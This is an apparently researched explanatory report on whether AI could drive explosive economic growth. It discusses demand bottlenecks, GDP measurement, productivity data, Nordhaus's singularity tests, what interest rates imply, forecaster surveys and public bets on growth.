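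Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar overall. With baseline spending, which does not depend on income, of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts the workers' share of income to 5 percent, and people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Goods become 30 percent cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52. To keep output at 100, baseline spending would have to rise to 76.5, about double its original level.

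The standard reply is that owners can use their savings to build factories, which creates work for builders and counts toward GDP. Falling interest rates normally encourage this investment, but in Summers's theory of secular stagnation, rates can reach a floor. Measured GDP would therefore shrink only if nearly all wages disappeared, owners wanted few new things, interest rates could not fall far enough and governments did nothing. Imas thinks this combination is unlikely. People keep finding new things to want, and a government could give every citizen shares in a national investment fund, much as Alaska pays its residents dividends from a state fund.

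In a version of the model with investment, Imas finds that keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15 to more than 50 percent of output, which he calls unrealistic without many more profitable projects. But explosive growth needs investment on this scale anyway, so owners who expected such growth would have a use for their savings. For example, if an economy grows by 30 percent a year, uses $1.50 of capital for each $1 of output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, it has to invest 53 percent of its output.

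Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), however, warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that a shrinking consumer market could leave AI innovators with too little reward. In a scenario in the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), firms foresee this and stop automating further tasks, so productivity stalls. cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, answers that AI companies could grow by buying from one another, without human customers. GDP could rise this way, since new machines count toward it, but only if someone wants that growth.

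Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that AI may cause a slump by moving income away from workers, and that central banks can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy. So far, though, AI has added to demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that data-centre construction and rising share prices have together raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent.

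AI could also lower output slowly by reducing saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which old software competes with the programmers who would write new software. Wages fall, so young people save less, and there is less money to replace worn-out capital. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to act.

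### What GDP leaves out

GDP could also rise slowly while people gained a great deal. If free advice from an AI system replaces a $300 visit to a lawyer, spending falls by $300 even though the client gets the same help. Real GDP falls too, unless statisticians treat the free advice as the same service at a lower price. The client can spend the $300 on something else, but GDP still wouldn't include the benefit to people who could never afford a lawyer.

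An IMF article (2026) argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution, because it includes huge spending on equipment, and understates the wider benefits. For example, firms often record the cost of training models as a running expense, although it is an investment.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such gaps could hide an explosion. They cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. AI could be a larger omission. The newsletter Import AI describes a study in which US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew almost 24-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. If consumers spent 0.1 percent of GDP on a service improving at that rate, counting the improvement in full would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. To hide 27 points, the service would have to take more than 8 percent of all spending, and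 statisticians would be unlikely to overlook that. The adjustment also overstates the improvement, since it relies partly on the falling price of reaching a fixed test score, and cutting that price to a twenty-fourth does not make a model 24 times as useful.

### Telling a delay from a ceiling

Construction times, slow adoption and weak demand mostly cause delays, which spread the same gain over more years. A long enough delay can prevent explosive growth without limiting how rich people eventually become. Scarce land, lasting bans and a preference for work done by humans set ceilings, which stop growth at some level of output even if it was explosive until then.

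Moll and Imas could be right, and so could Erdil and Besiroglu, because they write about different periods. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so delays are enough to support their forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu write about the whole century, so only a low ceiling on growth or a very long delay would prove them wrong.

Korinek expects the first sign of a take-off to be faster progress in science outside AI. Next, the value of cognitive work would fall, then robots that can build more robots would lower the value of physical work, and finally the economy would grow rapidly. If the process stalled partway, economists could use prices to help work out why. If power plants are only slow to build, high electricity prices should prompt more construction and then fall. If good sites are running out, prices should stay high while construction slows, and landowners should receive a growing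 share of income.

Weak demand would leave machines idle and interest rates near zero. If factories are running at full capacity and interest rates are high, weak demand is not limiting growth.

To test whether slow adoption delays growth or caps it, researchers could compare firms by how long they have used AI. If late adopters make the same gains as early ones a few years later, and the early ones are still improving, growth is only delayed. If gains level off even at the firms that have used AI longest, growth is closer to a ceiling. Comparing hospitals or courts under strict and loose rules would show how much of that ceiling is due to law.

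## What current data, markets and forecasters say

Explosive growth would be easy to see. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would expand by 6.8 percent in a single quarter. The US economy expanded by about 1.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports this as an annual rate of 4.3 percent, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up that pace for a full year.

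A smaller change takes much longer to detect, because growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points in any year. A two-point rise in the average could be distinguished from chance after two or three years. The one-point rise that Aghion expects would take about nine years, and a half-point rise would take 36.

Initial estimates of productivity growth can also be badly wrong. Kishor recalls in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that official statistics first put US productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent, and years of revisions raised it to 2.7 percent. The internet boom had begun, but the early figures didn't show it.

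Any change should appear first in AI companies and their suppliers, which have changed a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and that AI developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Most other firms use AI lightly or not at all. Growth in world output shows no sign of rising. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* that the World Bank expected growth of just 2.5 percent in 2026, the weakest in nearly 20 years outside a recession.

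### A productivity revival

US productivity growth has recovered from its slump. The data, which cover output per hour in business excluding farms, are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
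| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

So far this is a return to the postwar average, not a new regime. The third quarter alone looks much stronger, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but the first estimate for it was 3.6 percent. GDP growth has been just as erratic. Brown's (2026) chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* shows annual rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. The rate was 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

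Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, thinks the productivity gains have begun. His theory is that productivity follows a J-curve after a major invention. Measured productivity suffers at first because firms spend time and money retraining staff and reorganising work, which produces little that the statistics count. It rises later, once those changes increase output. In February 2026 he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025 and wrote that the economy was entering a "harvest phase", as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

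The evidence was that output had kept growing while employers hired very few people. Revised figures showed only 181,000 new jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Part of this case has since weakened, because the estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth has fallen from an annual rate of 3.7 percent to 0.2 percent, which means almost 1 percent less output in that quarter. Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

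Carollo and colleagues think AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. Much of the pickup in productivity came before generative AI had spread, so they attribute it mostly to other causes. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

An alternative explanation from CSIS is that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, in case demand recovered, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. This raises output per hour without any new technology. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers cut back the most after 2022. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut back the most. CSIS also cites an estimate of TFP, adjusted for how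 hard firms work their existing staff and machines, that grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026.

This is fairly good evidence that AI did not cause the revival up to 2024, when the industry data end. It is much less informative about 2026, because coding agents were still weak in 2024. CSIS also argues that a real technology boom should raise output growth, as in the late 1990s, when output grew by about 5 percent a year. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, business output grew by 2.6 percent and hours worked by 0.2 percent, which looks more like slow hiring than like the 1990s. The latest quarter alone does not fit that pattern, because output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent.

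### How data centres raise GDP

A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, before it has made anyone more productive. Suppose a company spends $100 million on one, including $60 million on imported chips. GDP includes the $100 million as investment but excludes the $60 million of imports, so it rises by $40 million. If the builders would otherwise have been out of work, hours rise along with output, and productivity stays about the same. If they would otherwise have built flats, GDP hardly changes either. Productivity rises later if the finished data centre helps other people produce more per hour.

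Estimates of the effect on GDP therefore depend on what they subtract. One estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), is that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. Furman estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.6 percent in total, even including the effect of rising share prices on spending. Figures like the first usually count what companies spend without subtracting what the same workers and money would have produced otherwise.

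Construction cannot fully explain the third quarter, because hours worked did not rise. But a surge in spending can also make existing workers busier. A factory running below capacity that receives more orders produces more per hour with the same staff and methods. These gains stop once everyone is fully occupied.

### Nordhaus's tests

Productivity is one of several signs that might come before a change of growth regime. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) what the economy should look like if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. In his model, this happens if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information and other inputs is above one, so that computing takes up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper.

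Nordhaus ran seven tests, and the data passed only two. The table gives the main ones with the closest recent evidence.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | When Nordhaus wrote | Recent US evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | Unclear: 2.3% a year since 2019, close to the postwar average |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed | Passes: labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
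| Capital grows faster than output, and increasingly so | Failed | Probably fails: growth in capital slowed through 2025 |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Passed | Probably passes: investment in data centres has surged |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Failed | Fails: real hourly pay rose 0.7% over the past year |
| Spending shifts toward information goods as they get cheaper | Failed | Probably fails: computers' share of business income is below its level in the late 1990s |

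Even the two tests that passed were changing slowly. At the pace Nordhaus observed, the singularity was about a century or more away.

The fall in labour's share is the most striking change since then, but automation is only one possible cause. Profits per unit of output at US corporations outside finance rose by 18.7 percent over the past year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Firms might earn more because machines are replacing workers, or because demand is strong and they can charge more. The wage test is also less reliable than it appears, because wages soar in Nordhaus's model but collapse in other models of full automation. Slow wage growth therefore does not rule out an approaching growth explosion.

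The price of memory chips is another reason to doubt a singularity. The argument for one relies on computing getting ever cheaper, but Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed the price of these chips up. The shortage is probably temporary, but while it lasts it works against the mechanism Nordhaus describes.

### What interest rates imply

Unlike these figures, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher than they are.

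People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and would rather borrow against their future income. Interest rates then rise until lending matches borrowing. The same happens if people expect AI to kill them, because they don't expect to live to use their savings. Chow and colleagues therefore think that interest rates should be high if people expect AI to go either very well or very badly.

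The standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth

where ρ is people's impatience and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone who is getting richer. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Few investors are certain of either, so the more useful calculation allows for doubt. Suppose growth will either stay at 2 percent a year or jump to 30 percent in ten years' time. The same formula then gives these real rates on a 30-year bond:

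| Chance that growth explodes | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 19% |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly return on a 30-year bond. The bond pays the same amount whether or not growth explodes, but the money is worth very little to people who have become hundreds of times richer. Investors therefore value the bond almost entirely for the futures in which growth does not explode, so a 20 percent chance of explosive growth lowers its price by about 20 percent. Spread over 30 years, that discount raises the yearly return only slightly.

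Inflation-adjusted interest rates are below the 3 percent that the formula gives without AI. Thirty-year US government bonds that adjust for inflation yielded roughly 2.5 percent during 2025. According to Kishor, professional forecasters surveyed early in 2026 expected ten-year bonds to pay about 1.7 percent more than inflation over the long run, up from 1.0 percent in 2023. The formula is therefore too crude to turn a particular rate into a probability. Rates this low do seem to rule out that most investors expect an explosion within a decade or two, but they do not rule out that investors see a one in five chance of it.

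Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were positively correlated with later growth in historical data, which supports the argument. But Kishor finds that before 2010, professional forecasters expected lower real rates when they expected higher productivity growth. Their expectations for the two have moved together only since 2011.

Investors' reactions to new AI systems do not match the simple version of the argument either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) finds that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had made explosive growth seem more likely. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts, or decided that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely than they had thought.

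The main objection to the argument is that investors may be wrong. Chow and colleagues reply that markets usually use the available information well, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading. But that profit is unusually hard to collect here, because someone who bets on rising rates may wait many years to be proved right and would receive the money just when it had become least valuable. People might also save more, not less, if they fear that AI will take their wages and leave only the owners of capital with an income. That would hold interest rates down even if everyone expected explosive growth.

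### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public to estimate average annual US GDP growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49. The median estimate for 2025–29 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent in every group. For 2045–49, the medians ranged from 2.5 percent among economists to 3.0 percent among AI experts. Most official and private forecasts for 2025–29 were about 2 percent.

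Respondents also answered assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

| Group | Median growth in 2045–49 after rapid AI progress | Median low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
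| General public | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

Respondents gave growth a 10 percent chance of falling below the low estimate and a 10 percent chance of exceeding the high one. The economists put the chance of rapid AI progress at 14 percent, the superforecasters at 13 percent and the public at 18 percent. People disagreed more about how such AI would affect the economy than about whether it would arrive. Economists expected construction delays and slow adoption of AI by firms, and some thought that an ageing population and trade conflicts would offset the gains.

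Slow adoption can explain why the economists forecast growth of only 3.3 percent in the late 2020s if AI progress is rapid. It is a weaker explanation for their forecast of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, when firms would have had more than fifteen years to use machines that outperform people at most tasks. The Anthropic Institute's middle scenario has growth above 3.5 percent in 2030, with AI able to handle only 30 percent of labour tasks. To expect so little growth in the late 2040s, the economists would need to believe that bottlenecks last a very long time, and it is not clear that many of them worked through the arithmetic.

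The sample is also small, as 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted finished the survey. The survey closed in the same month that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster, so respondents had not seen most of the past year's progress. In a later survey by the institute, roughly four in five people in every group thought that little about the world would change between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That question was not about GDP, but the result suggests that progress since the first survey has not changed minds much.

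In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress, included a productivity boost from AI in its main forecast for the first time, according to CSIS. The office estimates that a lasting change of even 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth would alter federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years.

The office's record shows that such adjustments are hard to time. It raised its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.15 percent a year in 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001, when much of the internet boom was over. Professional forecasters were no quicker. Their forecast peaked at 2.5 percent in 2004, just before growth fell to 1.3 percent. Their median forecast was down to 1.3 percent in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and had risen to 1.8 percent by early 2026. Forecasters who mostly extend the recent past will not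 predict a change of regime, so their agreement that none is coming is weak evidence.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, the lowest being Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two are 18 points and, in Epoch AI's *GATE*, 30 points. The low estimates mostly add up savings on tasks that people do today, whereas the two high ones allow AI to go on to automate everything. The estimates cover different countries and periods, so their average would mean little. Ege Erdil, the lead author of *GATE*, said he did not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States within ten years.

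Leaders of AI companies tend to expect more growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, according to Moll and Imas. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, a prospect he called outlandish. The figure comes from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario*, 2026).

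Elon Musk's forecast is easier to check because it covers a nearer date. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2 to about 4 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). These forecasters know more than most economists about the next generation of AI, but not about how quickly hospitals or builders will use it. They also run or work for companies that need investors to have high expectations.

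### Public bets

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that output per hour in US business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth has averaged about 2.3 percent a year so far, so Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Gordon can now win only if growth averages less than about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Even at 1.2 percent, the rate Gordon forecast in 2016, the average for the decade would be about 1.9 percent.

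A win for Brynjolfsson would show that Gordon was too pessimistic about the 2020s, but not necessarily that AI was the reason. Much of his lead dates from before firms used generative AI. Large revisions to the figures could still narrow that lead.

Moll's bet is about a much larger change. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the two sides agreed on 15 and 16 August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. The comparison with the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

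The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side should expect to profit if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine. The stakes have apparently grown since. EconoTimes reported that by November Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and Hanson had joined Moll's.

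Other bets cover the world economy and allow more time. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043. The economist Bryan Caplan will pay Holden Karnofsky $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, world output has been at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Karnofsky will pay Caplan $1,000. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that the second condition covers a catastrophe. Quadrupling world output in 20 years takes growth of about 7 percent a year, so Karnofsky could win without growth ever becoming explosive by Davidson's definition.

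Moll's bet will be the first of the three to provide useful information, well before 2033. If output per person now grows by about 2 percent a year, its growth rate would have to double roughly every two and a half years to reach 15 percent in time. Growth would then be about 4 percent in 2028 and 8 percent by 2031, unless the acceleration came very suddenly at the end.
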